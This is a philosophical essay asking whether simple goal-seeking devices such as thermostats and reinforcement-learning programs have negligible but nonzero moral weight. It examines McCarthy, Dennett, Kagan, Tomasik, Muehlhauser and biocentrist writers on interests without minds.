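# Do Thermostats Count a Little? Negligible Moral Weight for Simple Goal-Seeking Devices

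## The thermostat objection and the reply that accepts it

Moral philosophers disagree about which beings have moral standing, meaning that they count for their own sake and not just for their use to others. The most common view is sentientism, on which only beings capable of conscious experience have standing or, in narrower versions, only those that can feel pleasure or pain. A smaller group defends the agency-based view, on which having and pursuing goals is enough, with or without consciousness. The thermostat objection to the agency-based view is that a thermostat pursues a goal of sorts, yet it seems plain that it does not count. Most defenders answer by requiring more for moral standing than a thermostat has. But one could also accept that thermostats count, along with tic-tac-toe programs and other simple optimizers (devices or programs that act to bring about a fixed goal with very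 little machinery), and reply that they count for almost nothing.

### What a thermostat does

The user of a thermostat chooses a target temperature, called the set point, and a sensor measures the temperature of the room. When the difference between the two, the error signal, grows large enough, it trips a switch that turns the heating on or off. In an example from the computer scientist John McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the thermostat turns the heat on at one degree below the set point and off at one degree above it, and leaves the heating as it is in between. The switch responds to the difference whatever caused it, whether a cold night or a draught under the door, which is why it is tempting to say that the thermostat has a goal.

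McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, and did so "partly as a provocation" to people who regarded the practice as sloppy. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, the thermostat has no opinion on whether the heat is on, has no beliefs about its own beliefs, and need not understand the concept "too cold", which belongs to our language.

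McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines were all epistemological, meaning that they concerned what observers can know. We often cannot see a program's internal state directly, and simulating it might be a billion times too slow, but guessing what the program "believes" can help us predict its behavior or find a bug. He conceded that the gain is modest for thermostats, since anyone can understand one without mentioning beliefs. The benefit is a single description that fits every thermostat, however it measures temperature.

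McCarthy did not mean any of this to give the device a claim on anybody. He discussed rights separately and briefly, remarking that people probably should not build machines that could legitimately have rights, if that ever became possible. He treated such machines as a future possibility, though by his own account he already had thermostats at home, so he could hardly have thought that three beliefs and a goal were enough for rights.

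Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, went further on belief. He described the intentional stance, in which we treat an object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in quantity. A lectern does not qualify, because we already know it will stay where it is, and saying that it wants to stay there adds no predictive power. The thermostat does qualify, though Dennett considered it about the most degenerate case worth discussing. Its "belief" about the heat is barely about heat, because the same mechanism, connected to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett then imagined giving it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the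 job of buying its own fuel, and found "no magic moment" at which real representation begins. He concluded that the differences between the thermostat and us are differences of degree, though enormous ones.

A being has an interest, in the sense that matters to ethics, if things can go well or badly for it. Dennett's test does not establish that. He pointed out that the test works a little even for lightning, and told of an electrician who protected a water pump by giving lightning a "better" path to ground. Nobody would infer that lightning diverted to a worse path has lost out. (Dennett sometimes uses "interests" to mean desires, but there too he uses the word to predict behaviour.) Getting from "the thermostat has a goal" to "it is bad for the thermostat when the goal goes unmet" requires a further premise about value, which neither McCarthy nor Dennett supplied.

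### The agency-based view

In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), the philosopher Shelly Kagan defines agency as "having various preferences and desires and acting on them", and he thinks it confers standing even without sentience. In their review of the book, *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (2020), Brouwer and van der Deijl show that his reasons are largely intuitive. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, may feel nothing, but Kagan judges that switching it off forever would wrong it. He says much the same of imagined robots from another planet that show deep concern for their offspring. By contrast, he doubts that a creature would have standing if it could experience only the colour blue, with no pleasure or pain and no preferences about what it saw.

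HAL can have desires without feelings only if a desire need not be felt. Kagan favours a behavioural and functional account, on which a desire is a disposition to act in ways that tend, given one's beliefs, to bring about a certain state of affairs. He admits that this definition is rough. It also leads to the thermostat objection, since a thermostat would count as having desires too.

*Agential value*, a 2023 conference paper by Nicolas Delon, spells out the missing premise in more detail. Delon agrees with sentientists that all and only welfare subjects, beings for whom things can go well or badly, have moral status, but he denies that welfare needs sentience. In his view, some events are good or bad for an agent because they advance or thwart its aims, or because they involve the exercise of agency itself, as planning, exploring and playing do. If so, agents are welfare subjects, and agency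 is sufficient for moral status. *Consider the agent in the arthropod*, a commentary by Delon, Cook and colleagues on insects and their relatives, takes the same step when it describes agents whose "goals—and therefore interests—can be frustrated". The position's moral conclusion depends on that inference from goals to interests. Delon does not mean it to reach appliances, and he begins *Agential value* by saying that cars and computers lack moral status.

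*Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several other recent authors who, like Kagan and Delon, allow for welfare, standing or rights without consciousness, most of them writing about AI. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that certain AI systems may have well-being without being conscious, and Ali Ladak concludes that systems with "sufficiently complex" preferences and goals may have standing whether or not they are conscious. Ladak needs a qualifier like "sufficiently complex" because without one a thermostat would qualify.

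### The objection, step by step

Brouwer and van der Deijl press this against Kagan. If a desire is a disposition to bring about a state of affairs, and a belief is a representation of the world, then a temperature reading will do for the belief and a set point for the desire. They quote Dennett's remark that a thermostat belongs in the class of believers, add that moss growing away from the sun would qualify too, and conclude that Kagan's criterion is far too inclusive. Set out in full, the argument goes:

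1. Having goals suffices for moral standing.
2. A thermostat has a goal.
3. A thermostat has no moral standing.
4. So having goals does not suffice for moral standing.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that a thermostat has standing, which contradicts premise 3. The objector concludes that premise 1 is false, but it follows only that at least one of the three is false.

Sentientists, including Brouwer and van der Deijl, drop premise 1 and make consciousness a condition of standing. David Chalmers is sympathetic to this view in *Sentience and Moral Status*, but he leaves open whether a being without consciousness might have partial moral status, which he defines as mattering for its own sake to any extent.

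Other philosophers keep the link between agency and standing but require a richer kind of agency. In correspondence with his reviewers, Kagan suggested requiring more complexity in how a system represents and deals with its circumstances, at a level that HAL would reach and a thermostat would not. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen 2025) holds that autonomy can ground standing. *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status* (Wilcox 2020) requires the capacity for intentional action and argues that anything with this capacity is also sentient. Which premise this response denies depends on what "goal" means. If a goal is whatever a control device has, premise 1 is false, because goals that thin are not enough for standing. If a goal is the sort of thing a deliberating agent has, premise 1 can be true, but premise 2 is false. The objection needs to use one meaning throughout, and some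 of its force comes from switching between the two.

Denying premise 2 has some independent support. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that an explanation in terms of wants and beliefs should unify a range of behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers all and only those cases. A simple thermostat seems a poor candidate by this test, since one mechanism explains every click of its switch. Complexity alone would be a crude substitute for the test because, as McCarthy observed, cars are more complex than thermostats and yet harder to credit with beliefs or goals.

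The remaining option is to give up premise 3 and say that the thermostat counts. Writers tend to present this as a view that somebody might hold. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) note that "agent" in a broad sense covers thermostats and very simple programs that learn to play tic-tac-toe, and that some people might consider even this sufficient. They say that the idea merits consideration but set it aside in favour of more demanding kinds of agency. A few writers come close to accepting it. Brian Tomasik, who has written at length about the ethics of very simple minds, treats mentality as a matter of degree with no sharp lower limit. The online essay *Use preferences and agency for ethics, not sentience* gives at least some moral value to anything that has both preferences and agency, including microbes, and accepts that this may include beings without consciousness.

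That essay does not mention thermostats, and its definitions leave their case unclear. It defines a preference as choosing some states of the world over others, which a thermostat arguably does. But it defines agency as the ability to bring about preferred states "across a variety of situations", and it is debatable how much variety a thermostat can handle. A defender of the accepting reply has to argue that this limited variety is enough for agency.

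The reply is worth considering because premise 3 has so little argument behind it. Brouwer and van der Deijl say only that a thermostat "clearly" lacks standing. Most readers will agree, but they could believe either that thermostats count for nothing or that they count for too little to affect anything we do. Only the first belief supports premise 3.

### Standing, weight and a formula

To tell which belief is at work, we need to separate whether a being counts from how much it counts. Kagan defines standing as counting "morally speaking, in its own right", and he treats it as a yes-or-no matter. Beings with standing can differ in moral weight, which is how much a being's interests count against those of others, with a typical human at 1. Moral status covers both standing and weight. On the accepting reply, the thermostat has standing but negligible weight, meaning a weight above zero but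 too small to change a decision about one such being.

A simple formula shows what this commits its defenders to:

contribution = number of beings × weight per unit of interest × size of the interest

The contribution is how much a group of beings adds to the moral case for or against an action. The second and third terms rest on different ideas, but they are easy to confuse because making either one tiny makes the product tiny.

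Suppose someone leaves a window open on a January afternoon and goes out. The thermostat is set to 20°C, but the room never gets above 14°C even though the furnace runs constantly. The sensor reads correctly and the switch is in the right position, so on McCarthy's account the thermostat correctly believes that the room is too cold and is acting on its goal, yet the goal goes unmet for hours. McCarthy had a similar problem at home when a stuck valve let the upstairs overheat. Neither thermostat was mistaken, and he saw no reason to say that the system knew it could not shut off the hot water. If the thermostat by the open window has an interest in reaching its goal, that interest is set back, but nothing in the device registers the failure.

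The thermostat's behaviour does not show how large that setback is. A simple on-off thermostat does exactly the same thing at 14 degrees as at 18, so it is hard to say that the colder room is worse for it. The difficulty extends beyond thermostats. *Use preferences and agency for ethics, not sentience* points out that a choice between two fruits cannot distinguish an animal that loves bananas from one that is lukewarm about them, if each likes apples ten percent less than bananas.

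One could measure the setback as a share of everything the being wants. The thermostat wants one thing and is not getting it, so its setback is total: call it 1. A person who spends the same afternoon shivering in the same room still has most of what she wants in life, and her setback might be 0.01. If both had a weight of 1, the thermostat's trouble would be a hundred times worse than hers. No one will accept that, so on this measure the weight has to do all the work. Give the thermostat a weight of one billionth and its contribution is 1 × 0.000000001 × 1, or one billionth. Hers is 0.01, ten million times as much. (These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Nobody has a method for reading a thermostat's weight off the device.)

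Alternatively, one could measure the setback by how much there is to lose. A thermostat's goal involves only a single reading, so very little can go wrong for it. On the scale that puts the size of the shivering person's interest at 0.01, the thermostat's might then be one billionth. Its weight can stay at 1, and the product is again one billionth.

The two versions have the same practical implications for now but belong to different moral theories. The small-interest version is compatible with what Kagan calls unitarianism, the view that equal interests count equally no matter whose they are. A unitarian would save a drowning person before a drowning mouse because the person generally has more to lose, and can say that a thermostat has far less to lose than even the mouse. The small-weight version requires a hierarchy, in which the same interest counts for less in a lesser being. Kagan defends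 a hierarchy, though he thinks a handful of levels would be enough for everyday purposes.

The two versions also treat changes to the device differently. Dennett's improved thermostat shops for fuel and checks the weather stripping. On the small-interest version, it has more to lose than the old one, so its contribution can rise while its weight stays at 1. The small-weight version measures a setback as a share of the being's own goals, and the old thermostat's setback was already at the maximum of 1. Any increase would have to come from the weight, and someone would have to specify how much each new ability adds to it.

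Both versions have the same practical implication for the plain thermostat by the open window. Suppose the effort of closing the window would be a burden of one ten-thousandth of a unit to a passer-by. The thermostat's claim is a hundred thousand times smaller, so the passer-by may leave the window open if the house is empty and nobody is paying for the heat.

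## The case from degrees of mind

Anyone who gives a thermostat a moral weight of one billionth needs an argument that the right figure is above zero. Brian Tomasik has offered the fullest one. Unlike Kagan and Delon, he is a sentientist of sorts, but he thinks sentience extends much further than most sentientists believe, with a trace of it even in very simple machines.

### Learning from reward

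Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, makes the case for programs a little more elaborate than a thermostat. They use reinforcement learning, a method by which software learns from numerical rewards. At each step the program is in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and may receive a reward. Over many steps it adjusts its inclinations so as to collect as much reward as it can. A tic-tac-toe learner, for instance, might get 1 point for a win and nothing for anything else. Tomasik's argument has four steps:

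1. Sentience, and with it moral importance, comes in degrees, which depend on how many welfare-relevant mental operations a mind performs and how complex they are.
2. Present-day reinforcement learners carry out simplified versions of important operations in animal minds.
3. Those operations bear closely on an agent's welfare.
4. So present-day reinforcement learners deserve a very small but nonzero degree of moral consideration.

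"Present-day" meant 2014, and his examples include programs that run mazes, balance a pole on a cart or play backgammon.

Tomasik admits that, from the inside, sentience feels either on or off, not a matter of degree. But he thinks that everything is physical, and therefore that "conscious" is a label we give to certain physical processes, not a basic ingredient of the world. He compares applying this label to seeing faces. We see faces mostly in people and animals but sometimes in clouds or toast, because our brains respond to a rough template that objects can match well or badly. He suspects that we recognise minds similarly, by looking for adaptive behaviour, learning, a brain and speech. Most scientists are willing to call a bird sentient even though it cannot tell us about its inner life.

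He also argues that if sentience had switched on at a single point in evolution, two completely unconscious parents would have had a fully conscious child, which is hard to believe given how little one generation differs from the next. This is a good argument against a sudden jump to full consciousness, but a weaker one against the idea that consciousness began faintly, since the first conscious animal might have been barely conscious and its parents not conscious at all.

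Some academic philosophers also support gradualism about experience. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, describes "a view without sharp lines", on which experience is conspicuous in three evolutionary lines and exists in fainter but real forms in other groups. He had quoted Tomasik's argument in the slides for an earlier lecture, *Boundaries Consideration* (2019). But his gradualism concerns living things, and one could accept it without believing anything about software.

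To get from animals to software, Tomasik relies on neuroscience. Many reinforcement learners work by calculating how far events have departed from their predictions:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value the program had predicted for its old state, r is the reward it just received, V(s′) is the value it predicts for its new state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts future rewards. Suppose a tic-tac-toe learner rated its position at 0.5, and after its opponent blunders it rates the new position at 0.9. No reward has arrived yet, so with γ at 0.99 the prediction error δ is 0 + 0.891 − 0.5, or about 0.39. The game is going better than predicted, so the program becomes more inclined to repeat the move that led there. Neuroscientists have found that brief bursts of dopamine in the midbrain carry a very similar signal. The match is imperfect, because a program can learn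 from a batch of experiences at once and its δ can be negative. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so the brain may need a different chemical, possibly serotonin, to signal bad surprises.

Tomasik points out that an operation people and computers share, such as addition, need not matter morally. He argues that reinforcement learning is different because it gives a program goals and the reward function defines how satisfied the program is.

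This is the least secure part of the argument. The dopamine findings concern δ, which drives learning, but Tomasik distinguishes learning from liking and wanting, and suggests that pleasure comes from the reward r. The best-documented parallel between programs and animals therefore involves δ, which is less obviously connected to welfare than r is. Liking in animals seems to depend on particular brain regions, such as the ventral pallidum, whereas r in a program is a number that a programmer chose. Adding a constant to every reward can make all the "punishments" positive without changing what the program does. Tomasik guesses that we would care less about liking if it happened without learning and wanting. That may be true, but it does not show that learning matters where there is no liking.

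### Toy agents

Many people care about a desire or an emotion only if someone consciously feels it. Tomasik replies that a very simple system can satisfy a theory of consciousness, and he designs some tiny agents to show this.

Suppose that awareness of our own internal states makes us conscious. Tomasik imagines a program with a stored variable called "mood". If the variable contains "happy", the program chooses the action "smile", and if it contains "sad", the program chooses "cry". By this criterion, the program reflects on its emotions, because it checks its own emotional state before acting. Tomasik would not call it appreciably conscious, because checking a variable and branching on the result is about the most basic thing software does.

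Tomasik's more elaborate agent is a robot built to fit global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among its parts. The robot has sensors for light, temperature and its own energy level, and more of each brings more reward. It compares each reward with its historical average, picks the one furthest from its average, and broadcasts that one to the rest of its program. A reward far above average would count as conscious pleasure and one far below as conscious pain. The robot then adjusts its behaviour, for example by avoiding dark corners, and logs these episodes so that it can report them when a user asks. Tomasik expects most people to deny that the robot is sentient. He thinks it is marginally sentient, and would think the same if it existed only in a virtual world with no screen display to arouse sympathy.

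On his website, Reducing Suffering, he adds an agent that supposedly imagines the consequences of its actions before choosing one. The function that does the imagining, ImagineTakingAction, only looks up a stored number, and the agent makes the same choices without it.

Tomasik sees a version of Campbell's law here, the principle that people will game any simple measure once something depends on it. For example, scientists test animals for self-awareness by checking whether they notice a mark on their own face in a mirror. An engineer could train a robot to pass this test by detecting a dye spot in its reflection and touching its face.

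These examples make it hard to maintain that moral standing begins at one simple capacity. If it begins at self-reflection, either the mood program has standing or self-reflection as defined so far is not enough. The obvious remedy is to require several capacities, each in a reasonably rich form. Tomasik agrees that we should use many tests, but notes that a machine could pass some and fail others, and he thinks it fair to call such a machine less conscious.

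One could equally say that a machine has to pass every test, and that anything that falls short is not conscious. A 2007 paper that Tomasik discusses drew a similar lesson. It showed that networks of fewer than ten neurons would satisfy many scientific theories of consciousness, rejected that result as absurd, and concluded that consciousness must take more than a few simple principles. Tomasik concludes from the same networks that tiny brains have a tiny degree of consciousness. Toy agents cannot settle which conclusion is right. They show that no short test will locate the cutoff below which moral weight is exactly zero, but such a cutoff may still exist.

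Tomasik has further reasons for doubting that there is. If we removed the capacity for language from a human brain, he argues on Reducing Suffering, we would not remove all of its moral value. We could go on removing one seemingly unimportant capacity after another until we had something like a rock, and he can see no step at which the lights would go out. Reducing Suffering's *Bacteria, Plants, and Graded Sentience* considers the suggestion that the extras count only in the presence of some essential ingredient. Tomasik allows that anyone may choose to care in that way. He doubts, though, that a single trait could capture everything that moves us about a mind in agony, and he expects that we would find faint resemblances to any such trait in other physical systems. Nor is he impressed by the comparison with water turning to steam, because he thinks that even there every measurable property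 changes continuously, if steeply. (That is a poor example for him. At ordinary pressure, water's density drops by a factor of more than a thousand when it boils.)

Tomasik concludes that the weight function, which takes a being's features and returns its moral weight, is probably above zero for nearly every physical process, though it may fall very steeply. But gradual change does not guarantee this. A braking car slows continuously and still stops. Moral weight could likewise shrink in small steps as we remove capacities, and reach zero well before we get to a rock. To rule this out, Tomasik needs a reason why the weight can never be zero.

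### Distance from a concept

He offers one in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014). Imagine a space with a dimension for every feature that things can have, such as how much they remember or how flexibly they act. Each thing is a point in this space. The things we confidently call conscious lie close together, and "consciousness" is our name for the cluster. A thermostat is a long way from the centre of the cluster, but the distance is finite. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik* (2016), a grantmaker's notes on a discussion with him, explains how he turns distance into degree: a thing fits a concept in inverse proportion to its distance from the centre. In the simplest form,

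fit = 1 ÷ distance

One divided by a finite number is never zero. So everything fits the concept of consciousness to some degree, and if moral weight depends on the fit, everything has some moral weight. Tomasik accepts that this makes him a kind of panpsychist, someone who sees mind everywhere, but he does not mean that simple things have miniature human thoughts. While carrying flies out of his house in a plastic bag, he wondered whether being a proton pump, which moves particles across a cell membrane, felt like this. He decided it did not, because the pump has none of the machinery for seeing flies, understanding what they are or making an effort.

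Tomasik thinks the argument applies to every concept except those that match a strict division in nature, such as matter and antimatter. He says that if he valued life instead of consciousness, he would be a hylozoist, someone who holds that all matter is alive, for much the same reasons. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, since viruses have genes and evolve but have no metabolism of their own. Tomasik regards the textbook requirement that living things have cells as arbitrary, because cells are just one way of having an organised structure, and rocks have an organised structure too. Rocks also absorb and release energy, shrink with age as they weather, and "reproduce" by splitting into smaller rocks.

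Anyone who bases moral standing on goals could therefore replace "conscious" with "agent" and conclude that everything is an agent to some degree. But they could also replace it with "furniture" or "mammal", and Tomasik is willing to say that a turtle is very slightly a mammal.

### Sea slugs and brutalist buildings

The other participant in the 2016 conversation was Luke Muehlhauser, a research analyst who was investigating which beings Open Philanthropy should care about. He and Tomasik both believed that consciousness is physical, that it depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, and that the line between conscious and unconscious systems is blurred. But Muehlhauser thought that a system needs certain features, interacting in the right way, to have any consciousness at all.

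Muehlhauser asked Tomasik to consider someone fond of contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine. It would be odd to tell her that sea slugs are also, a little bit, contemporary Ukrainian brutalist architecture, and odder still to conclude that she should be a little bit fond of sea slugs. Yet slugs and those buildings are a finite distance apart in the space of all possible features. Muehlhauser complained that Tomasik's panpsychism was just one instance of "pan-everythingism about everything", and that we therefore learn nothing from it about consciousness in particular.

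Tomasik granted that in ordinary conversation we describe a thing by the concept it fits best. But he replied that very low degrees of fit matter to someone who is trying to maximise something and faces an enormous number of marginal cases, such as a maximiser of tables deciding whether electrons count. This reply explains when a tiny degree of fit would matter, but it assumes that the degree is above zero, which Muehlhauser denied.

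The assumption comes from the choice of formula. Suppose, for illustration, that a person is at a distance of 1 from the centre of the cluster and a thermostat is at 50. On the inverse rule, the person's fit is 1 and the thermostat's is 0.02. On a different rule, fit starts at 1 and falls by a tenth with each further unit of distance until it reaches zero. Something at a distance of 6 then has a fit of 0.5, and everything from 11 outwards, including the thermostat, has a fit of zero. Neither rule involves a sudden jump, and both use the same finite distances, so their being finite gives us no reason to prefer the inverse rule. In a passage that Tomasik himself quotes on Reducing Suffering, Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley describe "consciousness" as a cluster concept and say that some combinations of features definitely fail to qualify. This suggests that the second rule is closer to how we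 use such concepts.

The inverse rule also has difficulty producing small enough weights. As an illustration, the notes of the conversation give a human a 99 percent fit with "conscious" and an electron about 0.01 percent. If moral weight were proportional to fit, an electron would have about one ten-thousandth of a person's weight, and a thermostat presumably more. Suppose the thermostat by the open window suffers a total setback, of size 1, as in the small-weight version of the reply. Its claim would then be at least as large as the passer-by's burden of one ten-thousandth, and he might have to close the window for its sake. Tomasik never proposed using those percentages as weights, and he had no numerical estimate of the electron's weight. But he needs a function that falls much faster than the inverse of distance and still never reaches zero, and geometry doesn't require either.

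A further problem is that Tomasik lets moral concern determine the degree of consciousness. He discusses an objection from Augustine Lee, who compared consciousness to driving. A car can drive, but that does not mean its steering wheel has a bit of "drive"-ness. Tomasik calls this a valid point that may be a reason to attribute less consciousness to simple physical processes. He then recommends that we call a process conscious to a given degree if we feel that degree of moral concern about it. But then the thermostat's degree of consciousness cannot be our reason for being concerned about it. A person who feels no concern for thermostats could correctly follow Tomasik's recommendation and set their consciousness at zero. This might not trouble Tomasik, because he describes panpsychism as a kind of poetry and says it is legitimate to care about some processes and not others. Still, the distance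 argument gives no reason for concern to someone who does not already share his.

The four-step argument holds up better. A reinforcement learner and a mouse both revise their behaviour when rewards differ from predictions, and this is arguably part of what makes the mouse's life go well or badly. Sea slugs and Ukrainian buildings share nothing that an admirer of brutalism would care about. Muehlhauser can reply that one part is worth nothing without the others, as with the steering wheel, and we would need to know much more about how feeling arises to tell whether he is right. Still, the case for a small positive weight is stronger where we can name the shared operation and explain its connection with welfare. Tic-tac-toe learners therefore have a better claim than thermostats, which do not learn, and thermostats have a better claim than rocks.

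Muehlhauser (2017) thinks it is hard to say where moral weight reaches zero. In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, he recounts that he began his research hoping to find good reasons for drawing a line somewhere among the animals, for example between those with and without a cortex, but found no convincing reason for any line beyond having a nervous system at all. He also remarks that AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, might have negligible moral weight even if it is conscious. So he objects to an argument that assigns negligible weight to everything, but not to negligible weights as such.

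### Fruit flies and laptops

Most of Tomasik's numbers compare machines with insects. In the 2014 paper he suggests that a fruit fly might matter thousands of times more than a reinforcement learner, per learning update. "I'm making up this number," he warns, though he finds it plausible given that a fly has about 100,000 neurons and that a learning program does more than one or two neurons could. On the other hand, a computer can run thousands of updates in the time a fly takes for one. If both figures are 5,000, they cancel out:

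5,000 updates × 1/5,000 of a fly per update = 1 fly

Tomasik therefore concludes that the learning programs on a graduate student's laptop may be roughly as important as one insect. The two unknowns cancel only because he describes both as "thousands". If the first were in the millions, the laptop would count for about a thousandth of a fly. He expects to revise the estimate substantially, but for now he thinks insects are a vastly greater concern than programs, because the world has about ten billion billion insects and far fewer AI students.

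Tomasik does not think insects are negligible. On Reducing Suffering, again "just making up numbers", he puts a dog within a factor of 2 of a human being, a chicken within a factor of 4 and an insect within a factor of 150. He does not combine these guesses with the one comparing the laptop to an insect. If we do, the student's laptop could count for as much as 1/150 of a person. That weight is not negligible, and closing the lid while the learning programs are running might call for some thought. The idea that minds come in degrees does not settle how large the weights are, and the reply to the thermostat objection works only if they are extremely small.

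It is also unclear which interest the laptop's weight should multiply. Reducing Suffering's *Why Your Laptop May Be Marginally Sentient* argues that even a computer with no learning programs has a good deal in common with a brain. Such a computer divides its processing time among competing tasks, has working and long-term memory, and monitors its own performance. Most of its applications have implicit goals that a software error or a power cut can thwart. But Tomasik concedes that it is "not very clear what a computer wants and what would make it suffer". The formula in the previous section requires an interest of a definite size, and it is hard to say even what a laptop's interest is in. A thermostat's goal is easier to identify because the set point is printed on the dial.

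Tomasik's view is closer to the small-interest version of the reply, although some of his language suggests the small-weight version. Tomasik (2017), in *Machine Sentience and Robot Rights*, proposes giving less sentient beings less weight when we add up wellbeing. But he also says, on Reducing Suffering, that if a pig and Socrates feel satisfied by running nearly the same algorithm, their satisfaction has comparable worth. On his view, a simple being counts for less because it feels less, not because its feelings are discounted for belonging to a lower kind of being.

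In a 2021 interview quoted in *Key questions about artificial sentience*, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that a reinforcement learner receiving negative rewards may be feeling pain "to some very limited degree".

### Consciousness, goals or both

Thermostats do not learn, so the four-step argument does not cover them directly. Tomasik connects the two cases by imagining a reinforcement learner that learns to turn on the heat when the room is cold and the cooling when it is hot. Once trained, it may behave exactly like an ordinary thermostat that was never trained. Tomasik finds it plausible to care about goal-directed agents of this kind, because "things can still be better or worse for them". When a player shoots a computer-controlled character in a video game, the character fails to achieve what it was striving for, even if it was only following rules that a programmer wrote.

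He supports this with the case of an elderly woman whose brain has lost the ability to learn from reward. She would keep her existing habits and preferences, and could still be a friend and tell us about her experiences. We would obviously still care about her. Her case shows that learning is not necessary for moral standing, but it does not show that goals are sufficient, because she still has experiences.

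Tomasik would not think this matters much, because he does not separate goals from consciousness as Kagan and Delon do. In his 2017 interview he says that a thermostat might have an "extremely tiny degree of consciousness" insofar as it is "aware" of the temperature and acts to achieve its "goal". He puts the words in scare quotes because he thinks almost everything they normally imply is missing. For him, planning, learning from reward and having a model of oneself each add to the degree of consciousness. Pursuing a goal is therefore part of consciousness, and his view is about both goals and consciousness. In the 2014 paper he says it makes no fundamental difference whether we count such abilities as part of sentience or as valuable in addition to it, since the conclusions are much the same.

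Tomasik reaches the same conclusion whether moral weight depends on sentience or agency, because he already holds that simple goal-seekers are faintly sentient. Of his arguments, the one from toy agents is easy to apply to a purely agency-based view. He could ask Kagan or Ladak to name the ability that makes an agent complex enough to count, and then write a trivial program that has it. If they name planning, he could point to a tic-tac-toe program that looks one move ahead. A defender of the agency-based view could respond as Tomasik does, by saying that agency comes in degrees and that the tic-tac-toe program has very little.

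The distance argument would also transfer, but Muehlhauser's objection would still apply, and agency would extend much further than most defenders of the view would like. Tomasik notes that if goal-seeking is enough, then path planners and machine-translation systems count, and we can see something similar in a protein that folds so as to minimise its energy. He takes comfort in the thought that the weights can be "exceedingly minuscule". The agency-based view would be safer if it relied on a more specific feature that thermostats share with animals and that folding proteins arguably lack, such as comparing a measurement with a target and acting on the difference.

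Tomasik's explanation of why the weights are so small is harder to use on the agency-based view. He thinks a thermostat counts for almost nothing because it feels almost nothing. On the agency-based view, the reason would have to be that the thermostat has very little agency, and ranking machines by agency gives a different order. A program that plays Go brilliantly and feels nothing would still have a goal and great skill in pursuing it, so its weight might not be small unless breadth of goals counts for more than skill.

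People who hold the agency-based view, that goals matter even where nothing is felt, also cannot use Tomasik's reason for caring about the thermostat. If a room is stuck at 14 degrees, Tomasik can say that the thermostat's frustration is very slightly bad because it is a faint version of suffering. They need another reason why the cold is bad for the thermostat.

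## The case from interests without minds

Environmental ethicists faced the same difficulty with trees. A drought seems bad for a maple, although the maple presumably feels nothing. Biocentrists, who believe every living thing has moral standing, had to explain how that could be. Their explanation does not depend on faint traces of consciousness, so if it works for maples, it may also work for thermostats.

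### Trees that count, and how much

In *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978), Kenneth Goodpaster distinguished considerability, which is whether a being deserves any moral consideration, from significance, which is how much it deserves when its claims conflict with those of others. These correspond to moral standing and moral weight. He argued that being alive is enough for considerability, but he left open how a tree compares with a dog and accepted that people have to eat living things. Spelman (2022), in *Theories of Moral Considerability*, likewise points out that a biocentrist can give plants moral consideration without giving them the same kind or amount that humans receive.

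W. Murray Hunt asked why moral consideration should stop at living things. Goodpaster (1980), in *On stopping at everything*, replied that it makes sense to attribute interests to living things but not to inanimate objects. He argued that morality is bound up with doing good and avoiding harm, and that these ideas don't apply to something that can't be benefited or harmed. So Goodpaster would have denied that a thermostat has any moral standing, and anyone who disagrees has to show how things can go well or badly for it.

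In *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*, Paul Taylor (1981) based a life-centred ethics on the idea that organisms have a good of their own. He held that every organism, and nothing else, is a "teleological centre of life", meaning that its activity is directed at goals. A plant, for example, grows towards the light, and we can judge events from its standpoint by whether they help or harm it, even though it has no opinion about them.

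Taylor gave all organisms equal worth, so he did not hold a low-weight view. Gene Spitler objected that this makes killing wildflowers as bad as killing people, but Taylor rejected the charge in *In Defense of Biocentrism* (1983). Equal worth would be harder to defend if appliances also had a good of their own, because a thermostat would then have the same worth as its owner. A biocentrist who expects appliances to qualify therefore has good reason to prefer unequal weights.

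According to Palmer's *Attfield and Animals*, the biocentrist Robin Attfield thinks that a tree has interests in water and nutrients and can flourish without experiencing anything. On his view, an animal has those interests and others, such as avoiding pain, and human beings also have an interest in making their own decisions. Attfield therefore finds much more value in the flourishing of a sentient creature than in that of a tree. He denies that anyone has automatic priority just for being human, in a passage that Carter (2005) quotes in *Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism, the Minimax Implication and Multidimensional Value Theory*. His view resembles the small-interest version of the reply to the thermostat objection, since a tree has less to lose.

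But counting interests would not make a tree's moral weight negligible. If a tree had three interests and a person had sixty, the tree would still count a twentieth as much as the person. Attfield widens the gap by giving sophisticated capacities such as autonomy precedence over simpler ones such as growth when both are at stake. *Reply to Clare Palmer* pairs this concern for psychological complexity with a rule that basic interests come before fairly trivial ones, but neither principle gives a numerical weight.

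Carter objects that Attfield's ranking could favour creating billions of people with barely developed capacities at the expense of many other species. He adds that once the harm to humans is enough to rule an action out, citing the harm to nonhumans "does little, if any, work". That is a serious objection to an environmental ethic, but it would be an advantage in a theory of thermostats, since we hope their moral weight will almost never affect what we do. However, Attfield would not extend his theory to thermostats. Palmer quotes him as saying that inanimate things have interests only in a "strained and metaphorical sense".

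### Teleo interests

John Basl (2014), in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, argues that biocentrists cannot restrict interests to living things. He distinguishes psychological interests, which a being has because of its mental capacities, from teleo interests, which a thing has because it is organised towards an end and which require no mind. Psychological interests require attitudes, such as liking or minding something. He thinks a being that felt the sensations we call painful but was incapable of minding them would have no psychological interest in avoiding them.

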